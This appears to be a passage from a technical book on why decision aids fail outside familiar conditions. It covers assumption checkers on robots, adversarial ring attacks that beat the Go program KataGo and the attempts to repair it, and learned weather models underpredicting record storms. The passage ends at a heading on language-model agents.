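Even an assumption on the list may go unchecked. Gautam and colleagues knew that their mapping program assumed the camera was in the expected place, but they did not write a checker for this because it was difficult. For the same reason, Cao and colleagues had no checker for a badly calibrated camera above the robot arm.

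A forecaster can sometimes predict failure even when a check is missing, because one fault tends to cause violations in many checkers. In *Proficiency Self-Assessment without Breaking the Robot*, Cao, Crandall and colleagues (2023) found that camera noise alone made eleven of the navigation robot's checkers report frequent violations. Gautam and colleagues also tried forecasting with subsets of the checkers, including one that covered only the robot's surroundings, such as whether the charger was visible and whether a path to it existed. Although every fault in the study was in the camera or the wheels, this subset separated successes from failures much better than chance from the start.

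This is the closest the experiments come to testing unlisted assumptions, but the test is lenient. The training runs contained the same kinds of fault, so the forecaster had already learned how a noisy camera affects the remaining checkers. It would have no such training examples for a fault that nobody foresaw.

Cao and colleagues also tested the method in six harder runs, in which conditions changed partway through. In three runs, the changes resembled the training data, and the checkers detected them immediately. In the other three, the forecasts that relied on checkers alone went wrong, each for a different reason.

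The researchers damaged the navigation robot's wheels so badly that it drove in circles. The checkers detected the problem, but the forecaster kept predicting success for a long time. The training runs had included only milder drift, which the robot could often overcome. A checker that records only whether the robot moves straight gives the same reading for mild and severe drift, so the most similar moments came from training runs in which the robot still reached its destination. The general argument for brittleness therefore applies to the monitor too, because it represented two situations almost identically when they called for different forecasts.

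When new walls appeared on the grid, a checker detected them. The predicted chance of success fell for two steps, then recovered because the robot was still getting closer to its goal. From the 29th step the robot kept hitting walls. Nobody had written a checker for the assumption that the robot would not hit walls, and the predicted chance of success did not respond until the 36th step.

A person moved each block away just as the robot arm reached for it. The designers had listed the assumption that the blocks stay put and written a checker for it, but the checker did not work properly. The forecast remained favourable, although the arm could not have finished if the person had kept moving the blocks.

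The researchers had prepared for such gaps by adding *progress checkers*, which they call "a sort of catch all" because they measure how the task is going without testing any particular assumption. On the grid, a count of collisions made the forecast drop soon after the robot began hitting walls. The progress checkers also showed within 30 to 40 seconds that the arm was likely to fail at its task, but they did not help quickly with the damaged wheels. Six runs are too few to estimate how often progress checkers correct a forecast, but they show that the checkers can react to a departure nobody listed.

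Progress checkers detect only harm that has already begun. That is good enough for a robot arm that keeps missing its blocks, because the supervisor can step in with most of the time left. An aircraft flying towards the gap between two Texas thunderstorms would have been on time and using fuel as planned until it got there, so a progress checker would have given no warning. Conlon and colleagues' test would also have given none unless the storms had first visibly departed from the forecast. These methods suit tasks that go wrong gradually and help least with sudden failures, where brittleness is most dangerous.

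Another approach is to learn what normal operation looks like and flag everything else. Cao, Crandall and colleagues trained detectors only on the checkers' readings from normal runs, so they did not have to damage the robot deliberately. The detectors separated normal from abnormal conditions with a discrimination score of about 0.96 on the navigation robot and up to 0.93 on the arm. The researchers tuned each detector and reported its best score, so those figures are probably a little high because of the optimizer's curse. The detectors also do not show whether an abnormality matters. A change of speed raised the navigation robot's average time from 96 seconds to 105, while camera noise raised it to 254.

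Listing assumptions is even harder when the robot's behaviour comes from training, because nobody wrote the assumptions. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) notes that learned robot policies usually have no built-in way to deal with open environments. The researchers train a detector on camera images from a policy's normal runs and have the robot attempt a recovery when the detector finds something unusual. This method needs no list of assumptions, but it doesn't identify what is wrong. Assumption tracking can, which helps a supervisor fix the problem, for example by cleaning the lens of a noisy camera. In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2024) use this information from the robot's self-assessment to explain its behaviour.

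People can also notice when a program's assumptions no longer hold. William Clancey and colleagues built OCAMS, a program for NASA's mission control that handles routine file transfers to and from the International Space Station. It works from a formal description of how the staff do this job, which goes out of date as the work changes. Its designers turned to helping the staff notice when the description no longer fitted. The staff can recognise a new kind of file or a changed procedure that no designer had listed, provided they still know the work well enough.

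## A superhuman Go program that loses to an unusual strategy

The board game Go is easy to describe completely, unlike the surroundings in which the robots in those experiments worked. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the best next move depends only on the stones on the board, the earlier positions and the rules. Go is therefore a closed task, like noughts and crosses but vastly larger. The general argument for brittleness does not apply to it, because that argument assumes the aid's encoding omits a relevant fact. If a Go program plays some kind of position badly, the cause can only be a limit in what it learned or in how far it can calculate beyond that.

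KataGo is the best-known downloadable Go program. Many amateurs and professionals use it as a decision aid because it shows its highest-rated moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. Researchers have mostly tested its play in whole games, but the results also bear on its advice, since the same network and search produce both.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo learns only from games against itself, a method taken from DeepMind's program AlphaZero. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how Wu cut the computing this needs by a factor of about 50. KataGo is built around a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a *policy*, which gives each possible move a probability, and a *value*, which estimates the chance of winning.

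A tree search then looks ahead in steps called visits. Each visit follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not examined, and the network evaluates that position. When it is KataGo's turn in a position $x$, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined after that move, $\pi(c)$ is its policy probability, $S$ counts the positions examined from a given point onwards, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves with high average values so far. The second favours moves that the policy rates as probable and the search has hardly explored. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the lowest value in the same way.

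An invented example shows how the network's mistakes can mislead the search. After 100 visits, with $\alpha = 1$, an ambitious move has a policy probability of 0.6, 90 visits and an average value of 0.99, so it scores about 1.06. A defensive move has a probability of 0.02, 4 visits and an average value of 0.985, so it scores about 1.03. The next visit goes to the ambitious move. If that move leads into a trap eight moves later, and the network rates every position before the capture as 99% won, the search finds the trap only if a visit happens to go deep enough along the right line.

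During training, the network's policy output learns to match the moves the search chooses, and its value output learns to predict who won. The training positions come from games between two copies of the network, so a kind of position that neither copy has reason to create rarely appears in the data.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to exploit KataGo. The program began with random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it predicted the reply by querying KataGo's network, which it could do for any position without access to the weights. The researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo and raised the difficulty whenever it won often enough, ending with a version that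 used 131,072 visits per move.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker then passed too, and two passes in a row end the game. Some observers suspected that KataGo was following the human custom of stopping once a game is clearly decided, but the researchers had switched off its options for human-style play, and it had trained under the scoring rules they used. They then forbade KataGo to pass until its only remaining moves lay inside its own secure territory. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they repeated the training and got a second attacker with a different strategy.

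The second attacker's training took 14% of the computing that KataGo's had taken. Its results against KataGo without the passing rule were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human with more than about 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer. More search clearly helps, although with only 50 games the last two figures could each be off by about ten points.

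### The ring

Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying all the empty points next to it, which are called its *liberties*. The attacker wins in four stages:

1. It places a few stones in one quarter of the board, where any strong player would write them off as lost.
2. KataGo surrounds them, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group.
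3. The attacker slowly encircles the ring from outside, while KataGo builds a huge lead on the rest of the board.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which decides the game.

In one game the researchers analysed, the attacker set the bait on move 20 and began the encirclement on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189, and the researchers think even someone who had played for a few months might have saved it.

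Rings are rare in normal play. Wu hypothesizes that information about liberties travels through the network from stone to stone and circulates repeatedly on a ring, so the network counts the same liberties many times and rates a doomed group as safe. Wang and colleagues found evidence consistent with this hypothesis. Changing the colour of one stone can break a ring with little effect on the score, the best moves or the other groups, yet it dramatically changes the evaluation by many versions of KataGo. They traced much of the difference to a few channels in one layer of the network, but did not establish the cause.

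Unlike the airline route planner, which had no variable for forecast error, KataGo receives the position of every stone, so its input distinguishes a ring from a broken ring. The failure is in how KataGo turns that input into a judgement, so better training could in principle fix it without any new information.

People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the KGS Go server. He also beat that program after giving it nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. According to *Human games*, the team's collection of these matches, he won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero, a separately developed program, at 4,096 visits. Other players have since used the strategy to beat several more programs.

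The attacking program did less well against two other strong programs, winning 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs. Pelrine's results suggest that the other programs share the weakness, and that the attacker did poorly partly because its search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs.

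The attacker plays like a beginner against people. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and over more than 2,300 public games on KGS it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's grade. An ordinary strength rating, based on games against many opponents, would not have shown that it could beat KataGo.

### Over 99% until the end

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the capture. In some games the estimate swung wildly before settling. The attacker's estimate was less confident and changed much more slowly.

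KataGo won only three of 250 games against the passing trick, although after its last move it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and on average predicted a win by about 135 points. The attacker's network, evaluating nearly the same positions, estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6%, which was almost exactly right. A network trained on such games could therefore recognize from the position that KataGo was likely to lose.

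Someone using KataGo as an adviser gets no warning of this failure, which happens even though the program's input is complete. The estimated chance of winning can also change abruptly between neighbouring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, built an 11-by-11 position that is won for Black and gave it to another Go network that had also learned by self-play. With 512 visits, this network gave White an 80% chance of winning. After the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, it gave White a 1.7% chance.

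With 2,048 visits, the same program gave White only 6.5% in the unbroken position. A cautious user could therefore compare the estimates at two search depths and distrust a position where they disagree. But Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, and in all five it still chose a losing move after a billion, so comparing two practical depths would probably reveal nothing there. The attacker had also adapted to deeper search. On average, the decisive mistake came about 6.4 moves before the capture when KataGo used 1,600 visits and 8.4 moves before it at ten million, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see the danger.

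### Three attempted repairs

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with a ring under attack. Five months later, the original attacker won only 6% of games against a new KataGo network playing without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against that network playing with 4,096 visits of search, still by capturing a ring.

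Tseng and colleagues tested this repair over a longer period, along with two others, and trained new attackers against each. They measured computation in GPU-days, the work one graphics processor does in a day.

| Defended network | New attack | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | a "gift" of two stones | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
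| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | ring with a small inside group | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | ring with many stones open to capture | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer network | ring with small groups inside | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

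Wu's repair was to train KataGo on known traps, and it works well against attacks included in the training. When he added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 network, their win rates fell from 91% to 0% and from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained an older attacker for 293 more GPU-days, and it beat the repaired network with a larger ring. The gift attack is the only one in the table that involves no ring. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, then cannot recapture because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. The network has an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason, so here too it had the information it needed.

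Over nine rounds, the researchers alternately trained an attacker against KataGo and KataGo against the attacker. The final network was still far stronger than any human and beat all the earlier attackers, but it lost to a ninth one. Another attacker, which had never played the intermediate networks, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the training did protect KataGo when it searched more deeply.

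KataGo's network processes the board mainly through local neighbourhoods, which may have caused its trouble with large rings. The researchers therefore trained a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. It beat professionals in two of three games, but it also lost to rings. The attacker's share of computing is high in the transformer's row because the transformer had little training. It was trained for 563 GPU-days, and the attacker's additional training took 409.

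The attackers used 600 visits per move, but looking further ahead does not seem to fully explain their wins at 512 visits. The three attackers that depended most on weak search still won 13–29% of their games with no search at all. The researchers also judge that an amateur could defend against each of these attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring.

In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, KataGo's developer stressed that the attack with many capturable stones and the attack on the transformer are still ring attacks. If so, the repairs keep failing against variations of the same idea. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of rings might eventually teach the network the general concept. But a person who has understood one ring can handle them all, while a superhuman network needed separate training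 for variants that look almost alike to people. The researchers suspect that self-play is a cause, since the program meets only opponents with its own blind spots, and suggest training against a varied population of programs.

### Where the matter stands in 2026

Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger, stronger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, and there seems to be no later published test of the ring on them. In May 2026, KataGo's developer was still releasing new versions, and volunteers were still donating computing time to train it. It is not known whether the current networks resist a newly trained attacker. The four rounds of repair suggest that they resist the published attacks but have weaknesses to new ones, though this is a guess.

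People still rely on the program for study. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's predictions of who will own each point to measure the tension in a position. The researchers tested the measure on KataGo's games against itself at four search depths, from 20 to 200 visits, and found it very stable. This is a good check for random error in the search, but it would not detect a misjudgement common to all four depths. KataGo's games against itself are also the least likely to contain a misjudgement that its training has missed.

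Fixing one weakness and then finding another also happens outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a neural network that interprets error signals in a quantum computer. An attacking program fooled it in 91% of attempts. After the network was retrained, the same attacker succeeded in 16%, and accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point.

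### Faults an opponent finds and faults chance finds

The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games against itself. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Both facts were poor evidence of how the network would perform against an opponent who searched for such a weakness.

Suppose a program has played 10,000 ordinary games without falling into a particular trap. If future games resemble those, its chance of falling into the trap is probably below 3 in 10,000, by a standard statistical rule. That record accurately measures how often the trap catches the program in ordinary play, but an opponent who knows the trap can set it in every game, and the program may then fall into it 97% of the time.

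For an aid in a contested setting, such as a trading program or a fraud detector, the useful measures are therefore how much effort an opponent needs to find a fault and how well exploiting it works. Tseng and colleagues used about 4,400 GPU-days for nine rounds of defence, mostly to train the attackers that the defence needed. Their attacker with many capturable stones took 1,401 GPU-days, although it failed against deep search. A defender has to find many faults, while an attacker needs only one. Secrecy helps somewhat, since the attacking program won few games against programs it had not trained on, but Pelrine could adapt the strategy to them. The tests also favoured the attacker because its target was frozen. A program that learned from its losses during a series of games might do better, and Tseng and colleagues propose research on this.

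The success rate of a trained attacker gives almost no information about how often a decision aid will fail where nothing is searching for its weak points, as when a route planner deals with weather or a decoder deals with noise in a quantum computer. The attack does show that a fault exists and what happens to the aid's estimate when the fault occurs, which in KataGo's case was that it stayed above 99%. Estimating how often the fault will occur requires records of ordinary use. For example, someone could search a large collection of human games for encircled rings and check KataGo's estimate in each.

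Even without a human opponent, an aid's own search can lead it to situations where it is wrong, as happened when Bakshi and Bose's robot planner searched harder. People whom an aid judges can have a similar effect. Loan applicants who learn which answers raise a credit score will give those answers more often, even if none of them intends an attack. Designers can call an aid's setting uncontested only if neither its own search nor the people it affects push it towards situations where it is wrong.

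## Learned weather models and storms stronger than their training data

The weather sometimes goes beyond anything in a learned weather model's training data, even though no opponent searches for the model's weak points as the attacking program did with KataGo. Forecasters already use learned models as decision aids. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that the US National Hurricane Center received experimental forecasts from one during the 2025 Atlantic season, and that its forecasters began using them to prepare official forecasts.

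A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves the equations of motion, heat and moisture for each cell, one short time step after another. It has to approximate processes smaller than a cell, such as the growth of a single cloud, but its equations apply to a record storm as much as to a breeze. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network $M$ that maps the state of the atmosphere $x$ at one time to its state a few hours later:

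$$x(t + 6\text{ hours}) = M(x(t), \theta).$$

Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ until its outputs match past weather. For longer forecasts, the program feeds each output back in as the next input. Learned models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones, but they learn about storms only from a few decades of data. Most train on ERA5 data from 1979 onwards, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model.

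### Removing the strong storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Because no data exist for such events, the researchers created test cases by removing storms from the training data. They used FourCastNet, an early learned model that required little enough compute to train many times.

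In one study, researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They removed a quarter of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015 by dropping every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the level of a Category 3 storm. They then trained FourCastNet on five versions of the data, five times each from different random parameters. They tested all 25 networks on the 20 storms of 2018–2023 that stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which they call Category 5.

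| Samples removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| none | fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| a random quarter, keeping all strong storms | about the same |
| all with strong tropical storms | pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| only those with strong storms in the western Pacific | many storms there fell well below 970 hPa |
| only those with strong storms in the North Atlantic | many storms there fell well below 970 hPa |

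The researchers ran 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee (2023) with each version, combining the five networks with 51 slightly different starting states. With the full training data, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all the forecasts, about a day late. Without strong storms in the training data, Lee first weakened and then strengthened slowly in every forecast, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Across the 20 storms, in forecasts that began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the storm stopped intensifying soon after that point. In forecasts that began a day after it had passed 988 hPa, the storm weakened.

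The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others at forecasting ordinary weather, storm tracks and weaker storms. An evaluator who checked only these forecasts would have had no reason to suspect a ceiling on the storm strength the networks could predict.

The experiment exaggerates the problem because the researchers also had to remove the two samples before each strong one, so the remaining data contained no tropical storm deepening past 988 hPa. Thousands of such samples are good evidence that storms stop there. The gap to Category 5 was also at least 18 hPa, while a real record storm might exceed the old record by much less. The result is strong evidence that FourCastNet cannot predict storms far more intense than those in its training data, but not that it fails just beyond the record.

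### Strong storms elsewhere

The networks that lacked strong storms in only one ocean did much better on that ocean's storms than the networks that lacked them everywhere, although still worse than the networks trained on everything. Tropical storms in the Pacific and Atlantic both get their energy from heat released by condensing water, so a network can apply what it learns from one ocean's storms to the other's. The data without strong tropical storms still contained many mid-latitude storms below 988 hPa, but these did not make up for the missing storms, because temperature contrasts drive mid-latitude storms and their winds follow pressure less closely.

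In April 2024, up to 60 mm of rain fell on the Dubai area in 12 hours, when the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that the learned models GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third model, FuXi, forecast less than 33 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Storms of the same type had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

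To test whether GraphCast had drawn on those storms, the researchers trained it further on data that capped the rain from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm. Its rain forecast for Dubai then dropped to slightly above 30 mm, while its wind and pressure forecasts stayed accurate. They conclude that the model succeeds by "translocation", applying what happened in one region to another, rather than by extrapolating from weaker local storms. However, the cap is a harsher test than leaving the heavy storms out, because it adds false records of storms that stop at 30 mm.

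Learned models can underestimate even storms within the range of their training data. GraphCast forecast peaks of 30–60 mm for five storms that brought 90 mm or more, although its training data included a storm of 126 mm. The researchers attribute part of the error to smoothing, since networks learn broad patterns more easily than small, sharp ones.

### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The study counted a record whenever the weather in a grid cell passed that cell's extreme for the same month in 1979–2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The learned models mostly had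 smaller errors than HRES over the whole year, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at almost every forecast length. The learned models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap.

Two replies in October 2026 dispute that interpretation. The three learned models were deterministic, meaning that each gave a single forecast. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, and Pangu-Weather and FuXi to minimise absolute error. The mean of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error, and their median minimises expected absolute error. Both are less extreme than the worst outcomes, so such a forecast can seem to have a cap. Suppose the best possible forecast for each of many days at one place is a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and the local record is 40 °C.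 The median is also 38 °C, so the ideal single forecast is 38 °C every time, which is below the record.

| Days selected | Average temperature on those days | Apparent error of the ideal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| above 40 °C | 40.7 °C | 2.7 °C too low |
| above 41 °C | 41.6 °C | 3.6 °C too low |
| above 42 °C | 42.5 °C | 4.5 °C too low |

The error grows almost linearly, although no forecaster could do better. Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting days by their outcome can mislead, so they also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both forecast a record, and HRES still did better. But *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result for temperature depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. On records in 2020, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, and larger ones when measured against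 ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on the observed records against both datasets.

The replies then compare ensembles, which give many forecasts instead of one. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, used the heat records of 2022. They evaluated the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none).

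| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the physics-based ensemble, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| The same, with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast (learned) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 24% | 9–17% |

These figures also depend on the dataset. The learned ensembles had no consistent advantage over the physics-based ensemble when measured against ERA5, but they again did better when measured against weather stations. Still, about half the station records were hotter than every one of the learned ensembles' forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

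Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles further beyond the old records. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles' advantage over the physics-based ensemble, on a score for the tail of the distribution, grew from 18–34% at the record to 55–62% well beyond it. Only 28 cases went that far, counting each grid cell and time separately, and most of the advantage came from the other cases. The learned ensembles were better mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble gave such extreme heat about eight times the probability that its frequency justified. On the 28 cases, however, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble.

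Both replies are consistent with the cyclone experiment, because a local record need not be a global one. Extreme heat in London may be ordinary in Seville, and a model trained on the whole world has data from both. Wessel and colleagues write that their results do not rule out that models have difficulty with events beyond their training data. According to Physics World, Zhang's team has also begun testing probabilistic models.

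### Better cyclone models and the failures of physics

Alet and colleagues trained their model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its five-day position forecasts were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Its three-day wind forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, the specialised US physics-based model. The researchers retrained it each year on data up to the previous December, which included decades of very strong storms, so these results show the value of better data but do not test extrapolation to storms stronger than those in the training data.

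Other learned models still have trouble with intensity. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts of 41 storms from 2025. They found that WeatherNext 2 gave the observed positions more probability than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the storms. But its peak winds were too weak, while the physics-based ensemble's stayed within 10% of the reference on average. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the learned model Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on storm tracks overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

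Past data do not limit how extreme a physics-based model's forecasts can be, but these models fail on extremes for other reasons. Global physics-based models use grid cells too large to resolve a cyclone's core, where much of its intensification happens. Both physics-based and learned models struggle to forecast when a storm's winds will rise by 30 knots or more within a day. Leading operational models scored just under 0.3 and WeatherNext Cyclones about 0.5 on a measure that divides correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than any member of ECMWF's ensemble had forecast either 36 or 12 hours earlier.

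### Ensemble spread as a warning

Forecasters make an ensemble by running a model many times from slightly different starting states. Learned models can also vary the network, by training several copies or adding random noise inside it. The *spread* is the standard deviation of the $N$ forecasts $x_j$ around their mean $\bar x$:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(x_j - \bar x)^2}.$$

A wide spread among an ensemble's forecasts indicates uncertainty. Researchers test whether the spread is reliable by dividing its typical size by the typical error of the ensemble mean. A ratio near 1 is good, and a lower one means that the ensemble is overconfident. In Wessel and colleagues' test, the physics-based ensemble had a ratio of 0.65–0.7 for short forecasts and about 0.88 at five days, while the learned ensembles were close to 1. The learned ensembles' probabilities were also sound for records.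 Heat records occurred 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, and 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted. A learned ensemble can therefore give useful warning of local record heat.

The spread among forecasts gave no warning in the cyclone experiment. None of the forecasts by the networks trained without strong storms reached the lowest observed pressure, and the few that reached 970 hPa did so because the calculation had become unstable. Sun and colleagues had reduced the differences between starting states to a tenth of their original size, which narrows the spread, but the five separately trained networks also had the same limit on storm strength. If each forecast's error is a shared part $b$ plus an individual part $u_j$, the spread measures only the variation in $u_j$. For example, if the forecasts scatter by 3 hPa around a mean of 982 hPa and the storm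 reaches 965 hPa, the spread is 3 hPa but the error of the mean is 17 hPa.

A good average ratio gives little protection against this, because 20 storms in six years barely affect a global average. Adding other learned models may not help much either. Zhang and colleagues found that the learned models they tested tended to go wrong on the same records, possibly because they had trained on the same data. By contrast, the errors of WeatherNext Cyclones were about as independent of the physics-based models' errors as those models' errors were of one another, and often more so. Averaging it with the models that the Hurricane Center already combines reduced the error in storm position by 28%. A large disagreement between a learned and a physics-based forecast might therefore be a sign of a ceiling that the learned ensemble's spread cannot show. Researchers would still have to measure how often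 such disagreements precede large errors.

### Detecting unfamiliar weather

An out-of-distribution detector skips the forecast's uncertainty and measures how unusual the data are. The simplest kind flags any variable outside its range in the training data. Others look at combinations of variables. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures how far a set of values $z$ lies from the training average $\mu$, allowing for how the variables vary together, as recorded in their covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

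$$D = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

The designer sets a threshold, such as the distance that only 1% of the training data exceed, and the program flags anything beyond it.

How often a detector flags unfamiliar conditions depends on how its designer defines them. One strict definition covers every point outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument that, with many variables, nearly all new data fall outside the hull, so a detector using this definition would flag almost every day's weather. They instead counted only values outside the training range of a single variable.

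There seems to be no published test of such a detector on a weather model. But the experiments above show roughly what two simple range checks would have done, one based on the region's history and the other on global history.

| Case | Check against the region's history | Check against the world's history | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strong tropical storms in training, forecast starts early | silent | silent | much too weak |
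| No strong tropical storms in training, forecast starts late | flags the pressure | silent | wrongly weakens the storm |
| No strong storms from one ocean, forecast starts late | flags the pressure | silent | partly right |
| Dubai rain, GraphCast | flags the forecast rain | silent | good |

Neither check separates good forecasts from bad ones. The world check never flags a forecast, because mid-latitude storms had reached similar pressures and other regions had had as much rain. A check on the combination of pressure and wind might have caught the strong storm in the second row, since the two are related differently in tropical and mid-latitude storms. A check of the starting state could not easily have helped in the first row, because the storm was still of ordinary strength. Checking that forecast as it ran would have helped little, because the model wrongly kept the storm close to the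 strengths in its training data.

### The limits of detection in theory

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any training method could guarantee a good detector. The method receives only normal examples and must choose a detector from a given class. At test time, unusual data come mixed in with the normal data. The problem counts as learnable if, as the examples increase, the chosen detector's error approaches that of the best detector in the class, and does so for every mixture the designer wants to allow for. Their answer depends on what the unusual data may look like:

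- If they may be anything, including data that look normal, no method succeeds. The only exception is a trivial class whose detectors all draw the line between normal and unusual in the same place.
- If they never overlap with normal data, success is still impossible when the class has limited complexity (in technical terms, a finite VC dimension) and there is no limit to how many inputs its detectors can accept as normal.
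- Success is possible under tighter conditions, for example when there are finitely many possible inputs and the class is rich enough to draw almost any line between them.

An invented example shows why no detector trained only on normal days can be reliable when unusual days can look like normal ones. Half of all normal days and every unusual day have weather pattern A. If 10 days in 100 are unusual, 45 normal days and 10 unusual ones have the pattern, so the best detector classes days with pattern A as normal. If 60 in 100 are unusual, 20 normal days and 60 unusual ones have it, so the best detector classes them as unusual. The training examples are all normal and are the same in both cases, so no method can choose correctly in both.

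The theorem rules out a guarantee against every departure, but a particular detector may still work well on the departures that actually happen. Designers therefore have to assume something about those departures, as the robot designers did when they wrote a check for each assumption. Such assumptions are easier to justify for weather than in most fields, because physics limits which storms are possible. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona in a weather model until the storm turned west, as Hurricane Sandy had done in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Designers could train a detector on such storms as examples of unusual weather, or add them to a forecasting model's training data. Both uses would depend on how realistic the simulated storms are, and a detector trained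 on them might still miss other kinds of departure.

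## Language-model agents tested against formal planning rules

Researchers cannot produce a record storm to test a weather model, so they had to remove storms from its training data. Language models, which learn mostly from human writing, are easier to test on unfamiliar cases because a tester can change the words of a familiar problem and leave everything else alone. A language model that proposes plans for a person to approve is a decision aid. An *agent* carries out its own plans using software tools, but it needs the same ability to plan.

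### What makes a plan valid

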